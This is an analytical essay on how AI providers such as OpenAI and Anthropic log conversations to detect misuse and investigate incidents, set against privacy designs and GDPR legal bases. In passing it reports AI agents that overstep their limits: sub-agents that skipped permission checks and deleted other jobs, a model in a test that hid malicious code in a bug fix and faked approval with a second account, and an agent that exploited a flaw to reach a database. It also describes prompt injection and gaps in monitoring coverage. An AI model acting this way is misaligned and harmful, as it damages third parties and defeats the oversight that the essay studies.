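OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of the argument. Anthropic announced the revision in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, where it still insists that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. It wants to compare activity across time and accounts, which requires storage for "a meaningful period of time". OpenAI also accepts that the most serious risks may not show in a single interaction. Its examples include an AI agent that drifts from what the user wanted and continues after being told to stop.

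OpenAI disputed only the claim that its own staff had to see the content, and Anthropic has since conceded much of this point for business customers. Anthropic still says human review of flags helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but in the revised system the reviewer can work for the customer.

Still, this does not refute the claim that providers need readable text. A customer's security team is well placed to investigate a stolen key, but if the customer is the attacker, someone else has to investigate. And a consumer with a chatbot account has no security team for the provider to alert.

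### What an incident investigator needs

Once somebody has noticed an incident, a safety signal explains little about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the necessary evidence into technical and organisational context. The technical part covers how users interacted with the system, what agents did, and any changes to their tasks or permissions. The organisational part, much of which contains no user conversations, covers design changes after release, safeguards, and who approved what.

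*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) shows why the technical part has to be so detailed. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the paper's framework traces failures to three sources: the system, for example its training data; the context, such as the tools it could use; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. In the earlier example of the chatbot that forwards a message about headaches to the user's employer, the email could have several causes, each leaving evidence in a different place.

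- **A prompt injection.** Someone may have hidden an instruction in an email that the chatbot read. It would appear only in the text that the mailbox search returned.
- **A misunderstanding.** The user may have asked the chatbot to send the message to "Anna", who is both a sister and a manager. To find this out, the investigator needs the prompt and the result of the address-book search.
- **A change in the model.** The provider may have installed a new version that sends emails without asking. The investigator needs the version number, and then has to run the old and new versions on the same session.

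The order of events matters in all of these, because an instruction that reached the model after the email was sent cannot have caused it.

According to rud.is's account of the risk report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. Whether the deletion was a mistake or intentional matters considerably for safety, but Anthropic cannot confirm its explanation because there is no monitoring record to examine.

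There is a much fuller record of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. According to rud.is, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models in July 2026, with the normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 searched for its target by keyword, found the wrong one, and offered an open-source software project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. It then used a second account to make the change look approved. From the outside this would look like a deliberate attack on that project, but the record of the run shows that the model targeted it by mistake.

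In a follow-up letter on Rep. Casar's website, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic to publish a complete timeline of three cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. They also asked for the results of resampling, in which researchers restart a model many times from the same point to see how often it does the same thing. Researchers can do that only if they have a record of everything the model had received up to that point.

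The institute's transcripts came from a test, however, so it could decide beforehand to record every run, and it was not recording customers' private conversations. The test shows how useful a complete record is to an investigator, but not that a provider may keep one for every customer in case something happens.

The better argument for keeping logs is that incidents often come to light late and by chance. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. These are operational failures, so the share for misuse or harm to users may be quite different. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic needed an outside tip in April 2026 to discover that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models through a route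 that had been open for several weeks. A provider that deletes its logs overnight would have no logs from those weeks to examine.

Retained transcripts are also useful when a filter turns out to have failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so Anthropic had no scores to consult. It instead ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. It found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 conversations that the model flagged, leaving aside those from authorised safety testing.

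This is a good example of the limits of scores alone, but it does little to justify a 30-day log, which would have covered only the last of the eleven months. The conversations also came from paid contractors, whose situation differs from that of a patient or a frightened husband.

Sidhu and colleagues admit that data minimisation can leave logs without the detail an investigator needs, and that fuller logs increase the risk to privacy. They recommend that organisations balance the two according to the system's risk, and they list how to do this among their open problems.

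### The missing error rate

The companies that reported the misuse cases above chose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. Neither company publishes how much misuse it would have missed with a shorter retention period, a figure that would settle the matter.

The length of an attack does not show how soon it could have been detected. Criminals used a stolen key for three weeks, but a good classifier might have noticed them in the first two days. Other attacks end too quickly for a longer retention period to prevent them. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Logs could help the victim learn what the intruder took, but only a very fast check could have prevented the theft.

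Storing more logs does not guarantee more detection, because someone has to examine them. Anthropic's monitors for its own internal traffic checked all of one category but only 0.2% of another. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models were all in the second category.

Providers publish some error figures. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the appeals. This gives some idea of how often the company bans the wrong person, but undetected misuse is harder to count.

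A provider could estimate how shorter retention would affect detection by taking the attacks it knows about, cutting the logs to seven days, then 14, then 30, and seeing which attacks its classifiers still flag and how much later. Because this would test only attacks the provider had already caught, the provider could also have outsiders stage new ones. In a similar exercise, a staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

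A provider can show such figures to its data protection regulator without publishing them. Safety teams may object that publication would teach attackers how long to wait between requests, which is a fair reason to keep the details out of a blog post.

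## The case that both aims can be met: monitoring without readable logs

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some misuse is visible only across many requests, and since the summer of 2026 both have introduced systems meant to detect it without their staff reading the text. If these systems work, a provider can tell a regulator that it holds less data while still monitoring for misuse.

A model needs readable text to answer, so in all these designs the provider's computers handle the text at least briefly. The designs differ in what happens afterwards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* lists what eight members of a security association for large US financial firms wanted to settle with Anthropic: who has the data, who has the keys, how much the automated checks can access, and when, if ever, a person may look.

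### Checking each request and storing nothing

The simplest design keeps no log. A classifier checks the prompt and the output while the model is answering and blocks the exchange if necessary, and then the provider discards the text. Because no text is stored, nobody has to protect a decryption key. If the customer disputes a block, the only copy of the text is whatever the customer kept.

GPT@EC, the European Commission's chat tool for its own staff, runs with the cloud provider's abuse monitoring switched off. The Commission is an unusually easy case, since it employs the people who use the tool and can discipline them itself. (EU institutions follow a data protection regulation of their own, but its Article 27 contains much the same duty as Article 25 of the GDPR.)

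OpenAI's zero data retention gives approved business customers a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, those customers are responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. Prompt caching, which avoids processing the same long prompt twice, can still leave encrypted intermediate calculations on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. Spoken outputs stay for an hour, and responses generated in the background stay on disk for about ten minutes.

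Anthropic's version has gaps too. Besides the classifier results and flagged conversations already mentioned, it does not cover beta products or Workbench, Anthropic's tool for trying out prompts.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, but OpenAI still offers zero retention on it to eligible API customers, subject to approval. Anthropic had decided in June that its most capable models needed 30 days of logs.

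A provider that stores nothing will have trouble detecting misuse spread across conversations, as in the earlier example of a person who asks two questions about hacking separately. The provider could keep the classifier scores and delete the text. That might be enough to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, because hundreds of middling scores from one account look odd. But the two questions about hacking would both score low, and without the text, nobody could check them for something new a month later. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the general point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

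### Letting the customer keep the log

OpenAI's answer is to have the customer do the remembering. It previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). If the clinic from the earlier example used it to summarise specialists' letters, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The clinic's server sends a letter, the model answers, and the existing classifiers check that single exchange.
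2. The letter and the summary go into storage that the clinic controls.
3. An automated system examines related exchanges together. An ordinary classifier cannot read encrypted text, so this program must be able to use a key while it works, even if no OpenAI employee has one.
4. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The clinic receives the full alert.
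5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the letters even then.
6. The clinic looks into the matter in its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

In August OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. The documentation online by late November is more loosely worded. It describes an option called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", under which OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews it unless the law requires that. OpenAI does not state there who holds the keys. The legal exception would make little sense if OpenAI could not decrypt the logs, so a customer relying on the encryption should ask OpenAI who can.

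Customers may not have a choice about Private Retention. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing, and Private Retention is one of the possible replacements. It also covers more than suspicious requests. For one of its newer API products, OpenAI discloses that it may keep a sample of requests, as well as flagged content, for automated review.

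### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026, less than three months after the 30-day rule took effect. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic says it worked out the design with more than 100 customers, many of whom understood the reason for the logs but could not easily accept them. A bank that lets one more company hold client data may have to notify its clients and amend its contracts. Many firms must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and those rules do not give Anthropic's reviewers access.

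The text of conversations is stored in the customer's existing cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the system then writes a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it from cloud storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that receives its other security alerts. Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on the conversations.

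Who runs the checks depends on where the customer bought access. On Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the deployment, the cloud company runs them and the data stays in its environment. This is convenient for customers who already trust Amazon with their other data.

OpenAI's alerts go to the company itself, which receives a category and a severity and can suspend an account on that basis. Anthropic sends its alerts directly to the customer, and neither its announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the product mentions notifying Anthropic's own enforcement staff. Those staff may learn something similar from the classifier results that Anthropic keeps under zero-retention agreements.

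In September Anthropic presented customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, each of which customers had to turn on. By the November release, according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's could review the conversations.

### Counting conversations instead of reading them

A third family of designs gives staff statistics about many conversations at once. It goes back to Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024. In Clio, Claude reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out names and other private details. The system groups similar conversations, drops groups that are too small, and has Claude write a title and summary for each of the rest. Claude then removes any summaries that still identify someone. Staff can browse the remaining groups, which might include "help understanding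 a medical diagnosis", without opening the husband's message about his headaches.

Clio found a network of automated accounts that used similarly built prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. To remove the network, Anthropic had to trace the group of conversations back to the accounts, which Clio's summaries are meant to stop ordinary analysts from doing.

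But Clio works on conversations that Anthropic has already stored in readable form, and Anthropic left out customers with zero-retention agreements. Clio reduces how much people read without reducing how much the company keeps.

Newer work tries to protect the raw data too. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* presents a system in which a language model analyses the data inside a sealed part of the server, and only anonymous totals come out. The totals satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in whether one person's data are included. A method M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S,

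Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without that person. When each person adds at most one to a count, the usual method is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65, and the published count is off by about two on average. That error is trivial if 3,000 people tried a new jailbreak this week, and the count is still valuable to the safety team. If only one person tried it, the published count might be three, zero or minus one.

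By design, the guarantee keeps the output from depending much on any one person, so nobody can use the output to find a particular attacker. Google built its system to help developers see how people use AI tools and where the tools fail, and the approach suits that purpose. A safety team could use it to decide which classifier to build next, but it wouldn't replace the classifier.

The table sets out the main arrangements. "Staff" means the employees of the AI provider.

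| Arrangement | Where the text sits | Who holds the keys | What staff receive | Who can read flagged text | How an appeal works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's zero data retention | Nowhere, apart from short-lived working data | No stored log to unlock | Results of checks on single requests | The customer, if it kept a copy | The customer supplies its own record |
| Private Safety Processing with customer storage | Customer's infrastructure | Customer | Category and severity | Customer | The customer may send text to OpenAI |
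| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's infrastructure | Not stated in OpenAI's documentation | Category and severity | Staff only if the law requires it | The customer may send text to OpenAI |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Customer | No signal described | Customer's security team | The team clears or confirms the flag itself |
| Clio | Anthropic's ordinary storage | Anthropic | Summaries of groups | Authorised staff | The usual appeal against a ban |

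### What customers could use by December 2026

Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the release of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on 23 November. Organisations must qualify to use it, and customers on Microsoft's cloud did not yet have access.

OpenAI had planned to begin the rollout in September. Its API documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The documentation refers these customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper.

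Both systems exist, and large companies can apply for them. It is unclear how well they work, because neither company's announcement includes a detection rate and a two-week-old beta has almost no track record.

### The exceptions

Even under the strictest setting, OpenAI keeps some content and lets people look at it.

The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material applies whatever the customer's retention setting. OpenAI says the law requires it to report such material. Few people object to this exception, but it means "zero" retention has never been literally zero for images.

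Safety Retention is a broader exception. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its usage policies or the contract, and its staff may read that content. The possible breach need not be severe, so if OpenAI suspected a company of helping to build a weapon, its staff could also read a chat flagged for a much smaller violation.

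OpenAI also has to tell the customer in advance and in writing, which is fair to innocent customers but helps any who have done something wrong.

The largest gap concerns consumers. OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a service for API and enterprise customers and did not mention consumer ChatGPT plans in its announcement. The man with the headaches has no cloud storage account or security team, so OpenAI still holds his messages in its own systems. Most of OpenAI's published misuse investigations involved accounts like his. For now, customer-held logs settle the argument for banks but not for most people who use chatbots.

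### If the customer is the attacker

Customer-held logs are very well suited to cases where an API key is stolen. The customer is the victim, wants to know about the theft, and can compare the strange requests with its own staff's activity. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If that agent had been running on a key stolen from a bank, an alert to the bank would have been the best possible outcome.

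If the customer is the attacker, they receive the alert and also hold the evidence, which they can delete. Even an honest app developer may have a user who writes malware, and the developer loses revenue by banning that user.

Supporters make a good point that checks on single requests continue and can still block the worst of them, so the attacker gets past only the second layer. They add that providers choose who gets these arrangements, and that a bank with a known address and its own regulator is a smaller risk than a developer who signed up yesterday with a prepaid card. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI also still receives the category and severity, and can close the account without seeing the text.

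The weak point is that the customer holds the evidence and could alter or destroy it. To detect any rewriting, the provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. Fingerprints would help the provider after an attack only if the text survived, so the contract would have to make a missing log a reason to suspend the account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such a scheme in its announcement.

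### Alerts that the provider cannot check

Because serious misuse is rare, most alerts for it are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 involves serious misuse, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a million sessions, it would flag 95 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in twelve would be real.

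A reviewer with readable logs can open the 1,095 sessions and clear most of them, but if OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, it has to accept the classifier's result, ignore it, or ask the customer. A firm whose business is testing other companies' defences will trigger "cyber misuse, high severity" several times a week.

OpenAI's answer is the appeal process, in which the customer sends the relevant text. But the customers who most want this system are the least able to send anything. A law firm may have to refuse because its documents are privileged, and OpenAI cannot distinguish that refusal from an attacker's. An attacker might also comply by sending a harmless extract.

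Anthropic avoids some of this by having the customer's own staff review flags. They are cleared to read the material and know what their colleagues were supposed to be doing. However, Anthropic may never learn whether a flag was correct. It also does not train its classifiers on the conversations, so a mistake that a customer's reviewer finds can recur unless someone reports it.

This also matters under Article 25 because a controller has to show that its measures work. A provider that can't read the flagged text must either rely on customers to report their results or estimate its error rates from staged attacks. Staged attacks can measure how many real attacks the system misses, but they are worse at showing how often it wrongly flags innocent people, because the full range of innocent requests is hard to stage.

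### Investigating an incident in somebody else's log

A security team can use a Safety Case without prompts or responses to see where to look, but it needs the log to explain what happened. Gogia regards OpenAI's system as a way of detecting misuse, not as a forensic record, and adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In his view, zero retention shifts the burden of forensic work to the customer.

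The customer is the right party to investigate many incidents. If a company's AI assistant forwards a private message to the wrong person, the company is the controller and has to decide whether to notify the regulator. It can also check the mailbox and ask the employee what happened. The provider would have only part of this evidence, even if it kept readable logs.

Faults in the model itself are harder to investigate without readable logs. Pogorelec notes that the monitoring can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Suppose this happens at 40 companies after an update. Each company sees one strange event, while the provider receives 40 alerts in the same category. That is enough to suspect the update, but the provider needs transcripts to find out which instruction the model misread. It has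 to persuade some of the companies to share them, when their lawyers would rather disclose nothing. A few probably will, and that may be enough, since engineers can try to reproduce the fault on a test system.

If customers hold the logs, the provider also cannot count on searching them again later with a better tool. When Anthropic discovered that it had run a contractor programme with its biology filters off, it was able to have a newer model read the old transcripts. An automated system could reread customer-held logs too, but only as far back as each customer had kept them and only if the customer allowed a new search.

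Private Safety Processing also has a drawback for data minimisation, which gets little attention in the announcements. Under plain zero retention, nobody had to keep the clinic's letters for monitoring. Under Private Safety Processing, the clinic keeps a second copy alongside the patient files, and as a controller it must justify that copy, limit access to it and delete it on time. The AI provider holds less than it would under a 30-day rule, but more copies of the letters exist than under zero retention. A hospital group can manage this, but a clinic with ten employees would have to pay for the storage, configure the keys and find somebody to read the alerts, and it might reasonably conclude that zero retention was safer.

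### Who checks that nobody is reading?

This approach depends on the program that reads customers' text passing on nothing except the alert, which customers cannot check for themselves. When OpenAI previewed its system without technical details, The Next Web observed that no outsider could test it. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible, because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that verification is the difficult part.

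Engineers can do this with remote attestation, which uses processors that can keep data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

1. The program starts in a protected area of the processor.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's key service compares the fingerprint with that of a version that outside experts have examined.
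4. If the two match, the service releases the decryption key to that protected area. If anyone has changed the program, the fingerprint differs and the data stay locked.

Companies already build products on this idea. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an optional service that processes people's messages with AI in an environment that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can see into. Meta promises that independent researchers will be able to verify this continuously. Google's system for private statistics likewise lets outsiders inspect the processing on the server. WhatsApp is a consumer service, so this kind of protection need not remain limited to customers with corporate cloud accounts. But Meta built its system to provide AI features, whereas a misuse monitor also has to report on some of the people it protects.

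Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If a provider added "user discusses pregnancy" to the list of alert categories, attestation would not stop the system from reporting those conversations. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine both the code and the categories, and do so again after each change. Misuse classifiers change often because attackers change their methods. Publishing the classifiers in full would let outsiders check them, but would also help attackers practise evading them. A provider would therefore probably have to show them only to a few auditors bound to secrecy, and customers would have to trust those auditors.

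Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, addresses these problems in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali argues that encryption, attestation and similar techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy, because outsiders can audit them. Tetali also names trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges for these designs, and calls the whole subject an open area of exploration.

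A customer who takes part today gets better protection than a promise that staff will not look, especially if the log is stored in the customer's own cloud account and that account records every access. But the provider still processes the text and receives or keeps signals about what people wrote, and it needs a legal basis for that even if no employee reads the text.

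## Which legal basis permits storing conversations to detect misuse

Storing a conversation, scanning it and acting on the result each require one of the six grounds in Article 6. The public task ground does not cover a private company that scans chats. On vital interests, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) that a commercial operator cannot invoke the protection of life in a purely abstract and preventive way. If the man with the headaches writes that he has just swallowed all his tablets, the provider can probably rely on vital interests to get him help, but it cannot use that ground to store everyone's messages in case somebody does the same.

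The case began when the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Facebook's owner from combining users' Facebook data with data from other websites and apps without their consent. The Court used the case to interpret most of Article 6, including the four remaining grounds.

### Contract, consent and legal obligation

A contract covers the processing a provider needs to deliver the service the user signed up for. The Court interprets this narrowly, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. Being mentioned in the terms or useful to the company is not enough. Answering the headache message and showing it in the user's history both meet this test. Misuse monitoring does not, because a chatbot can answer a question about headaches without anyone checking the user's conversations for misuse. The EDPB took a similar view of fraud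 prevention in its 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services. A contract also cannot justify processing data about the man's wife or the clinic's patient, because neither has a contract with the provider.

Contract works slightly better as a legal basis for incident investigation. A user who complains that the chatbot forwarded his message to his employer wants the provider to find out why, and reading that session is arguably part of the service. But this reasoning covers only the session he complained about, not a log of everyone else's sessions kept in case they complain too.

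Consent does not work as a legal basis for misuse monitoring because people who misuse the chatbot would refuse it. Users who did agree could withdraw their consent at any time, and a provider that made consent a condition of using the chatbot would struggle to show that it was freely given. Users also cannot consent for other people they mention, as when a husband writes about his wife.

Investigators can make more use of consent. After something has gone wrong, the user can press a button that sends the conversation to the provider. A provider could also offer an optional setting that records complete agent sessions for a few weeks, but a serious incident may happen to someone who left it off.

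OpenAI relies on legal obligation where it can. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so an American reporting duty is not enough by itself. The law must also require the processing. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) summarises EDPB draft guidance under which legal obligation can cover processing that is strictly necessary for express duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA, 2022), such as running a system for reporting illegal content. The DSA, which governs online platforms and other services that carry or store users' content, contains no express duty to search everything users write, and its Article 8 rules out a general one. Whether the AI Act requires any logs is a separate question.

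Investigators can rely on a limited obligation in the GDPR itself. A controller must document every personal data breach, including its effects and the controller's response, and that justifies reading the session in which the message went to the employer. A European court order to produce a named user's chats would justify handing those over. Both duties arise only after a breach or an order, and neither requires a provider to record all users beforehand.

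### Naming the interest

That leaves legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, treat this ground as neither a last resort nor an easy option. Before the processing starts, the controller must establish and document that it has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned do not override it.

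Suppose a provider keeps all consumer conversations in readable form for 30 days, scans them automatically and lets a few reviewers open the flagged ones.

The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective", as opposed to hypothetical. Being lawful is a low bar. As the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2024) notes, the Court held in a case about the Dutch tennis association that any interest can qualify if it is not contrary to the law. "Safety" fails on clarity, because it could mean almost anything. For fraud, the National Law Review reports that the EDPB's 2024 draft told controllers to specify the type of fraud they want to prevent and the data they need for it. A provider should probably do the same for each kind of misuse:

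| What the provider is looking for | Interest it could name | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API keys | Security of its service and its customers' accounts | Recital 49, on network and information security |
| Scams run with a chatbot's help | Preventing fraud | Recital 47, more clearly when the provider or its customers are the victims |
| Ransomware meant for a hospital | The hospital's interest as a third party, and the provider's in enforcing its own terms | Article 6(1)(f) covers third parties, and Recital 49 mentions malicious code |
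| The cause of an incident | Repairing the product and dealing with legal claims | An EDPB example about suing a person who damaged property |
| Evidence the police might want one day | Normally none | *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* |

Recital 49 concerns only the ability of networks and information systems to resist accidents and attacks. Detecting the use of a stolen key fits that purpose easily. A covert campaign against a prime minister, planned with a chatbot's help, has little to do with network security, so the provider would have to rely on its interest in enforcing its terms.

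The Court accepted in *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016) that an operator may have a security interest in keeping a log after a visit ends. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses after each visit. The logs also recorded the pages visitors opened, the time, and their search terms. The government wanted the logs to fend off attacks and prosecute the attackers. Most German legal commentators read national law as letting operators use such data without consent only to provide the service and charge for it. The Court found this too strict under the directive that preceded the GDPR, because the government might have a legitimate interest in keeping its sites running beyond any single visit. The EDPB (2024) still lists the continued functioning of public websites among its examples of legitimate interests.

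This helps AI providers somewhat, but the Court left it to the German judges to balance the interests. In 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court to determine how serious the threat of attack was. It noted that the government did not store addresses on a number of sites that the government considered at little risk. AI conversations can also reveal much more than an IP address and a few search words, such as details of a user's symptoms, marriage and finances.

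In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the Court again accepted network security as a legitimate interest, this time for a private company. It told the German court to examine whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to keep Facebook secure.

### Why a company cannot appoint itself to fight crime

Meta also cited an interest in sharing information with law enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crime. The Court held that this could not, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a company like Meta, because it was unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. Such a company may process data for that purpose when a law requires it to. According to EU Law Analysis, the EDPB's 2024 draft turns this into a general rule that commercial controllers may pursue only their own commercial interests.

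A provider that closes a scammer's account has a commercial interest in enforcing its contract and protecting its product. Potential victims, such as a hospital targeted with ransomware, also have an interest in detecting misuse. The judgment therefore does not make misuse monitoring unlawful as a form of private policing, but it probably does rule out keeping everyone's chats because the police may find them useful later.

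Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a controller has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities and passing on the relevant data in individual cases. If reporting is treated separately from collecting, a provider that finds plans for an attack while enforcing its own rules may report them, but it may not build the log in order to make such reports.

Incident investigation raises a different doubt, because an interest in investigating incidents that have not happened yet looks hypothetical. In a 2019 case about security cameras in the shared areas of a Romanian block of flats (C-708/18), the Court required the interest to be present when the processing takes place, but did not require anyone to have suffered harm already. AI agents have deleted the wrong jobs and attacked the wrong targets often enough that a provider can show the risk is more than theoretical.

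### Whether less would work as well

The second condition requires the provider to ask whether it could reasonably achieve its purpose "just as effectively" by less restrictive means. In the Romanian building, the residents had first installed an intercom and a magnetic card system, but the burglaries continued. Few AI providers have published comparable evidence, such as the results of storing only scores for a month.

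Read alone, the words "just as effectively" could justify ever longer retention. If seven days of logs catch fewer attacks than 30, then seven days are not as effective, and the same reasoning would favour 90 days over 30 and a year over 90. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the Court therefore tied necessity to data minimisation. The question is then how much an extra week of text contributes to a defined purpose, which a provider cannot answer without measuring it.

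The result may also differ between groups of users. If a bank qualifies for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it needs its own readable copy of the bank's conversations, because it offers that less intrusive arrangement. Its argument is stronger for consumers, to whom it offers nothing comparable, but it could still limit what reviewers see, or keep conversations for the full 30 days only for accounts with unusual scores.

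The case for logging all conversations is weaker for incident investigation. When a chatbot only replies with text, the user normally has the whole exchange in the chat history and can submit it, but when it uses tools, the user may never see an instruction hidden in an email or the result of an address-book search. A provider could therefore keep full records only of sessions in which the model used tools. This would give investigators most of what they need while storing data about far fewer people. Because this alternative exists, the possibility of a future investigation is a poor reason to store ordinary chats as well, such as questions about headaches.

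### The balance

Even a necessary log is unlawful if the interests of the people recorded in it override the provider's. The EDPB considers the nature and source of the interest, the effect on people, their reasonable expectations and any measures that limit the harm.

Storing chat logs has a large effect on the people they describe. The logs contain health worries and family quarrels, much of it about people who never used the service, and some of the users are children. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the EDPB's 2024 draft warned that some security tools analyse communications content and metadata on a large and intrusive scale, and that this can weigh significantly in the balancing test. A tool that scans every conversation fits that description fairly well. Health data also need an exception under Article 9, whatever the outcome of the balancing test.

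JD Supra's *GDPR*, a lawyers' summary of the same draft, explains that the expectations test concerns the average person and that an existing relationship with the controller is relevant. The average chatbot user probably expects the provider to store a chat that stays visible in the sidebar. Most people also know that email services filter spam and banks look for odd payments, so automated checks for abuse should not surprise them. Users are less likely to expect that a stranger might read the chat or that a copy remains after they press delete.

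The privacy policy does not by itself settle what people can reasonably expect. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the Court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. The wife in the headache message has even less reason to expect the provider to use her data, because she has no relationship with it.

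Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, lists several changes in the final guidelines that help controllers. Controllers can now count the benefits of the processing in the balancing test, along with safeguards that the GDPR already requires. Automatic deletion after 30 days can therefore help a provider even if the storage limitation principle already required it. Different interests can also carry different weight, so stopping a ransomware gang should count for more than catching a user who breaks a minor rule about romantic role play. Wery, a lawyer, finds that the guidelines leave it partly unclear how far a regulator may replace a controller's reasonable assessment with its own.

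On these factors, a 30-day log for detecting serious misuse by consumers probably passes, as long as software does nearly all the reading, nobody trains a model on the text, and the provider can show what keeping the log for 30 days achieves. The same log would probably fail if the provider used it to enforce its whole usage policy, or if any engineer could search it. This is a judgement about how to weigh the factors, and a regulator could reasonably give more weight to the people who never used the service. *Breyer* and *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* both concerned data less intimate than the full text of private chats.

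### If a user objects

If a provider relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 also lets people object at any time on grounds that relate to their particular situation. The provider must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their rights, or needs the data for legal claims. It must tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information.

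If objecting were enough to have a conversation removed from the log, attackers would object to avoid detection. A provider can argue that a log protects nobody if users can opt out of it, and this is probably a compelling ground for keeping an account under automated checks. It is a weaker ground for keeping a particular conversation. Suppose the man with the headaches writes that his employer's brother works at the provider. The provider could keep running its classifiers on his account and still delete that conversation early or block reviewers from opening it.

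A provider normally has one month to answer an objection, so a 30-day record may expire before the answer arrives. While the provider considers the objection, the person can demand that it restrict the data under Article 18, so that it may store the text but do little else with it. A provider that simply waits has in effect refused the request without explaining why. The wife has the same right, but she would first have to learn that the message exists.

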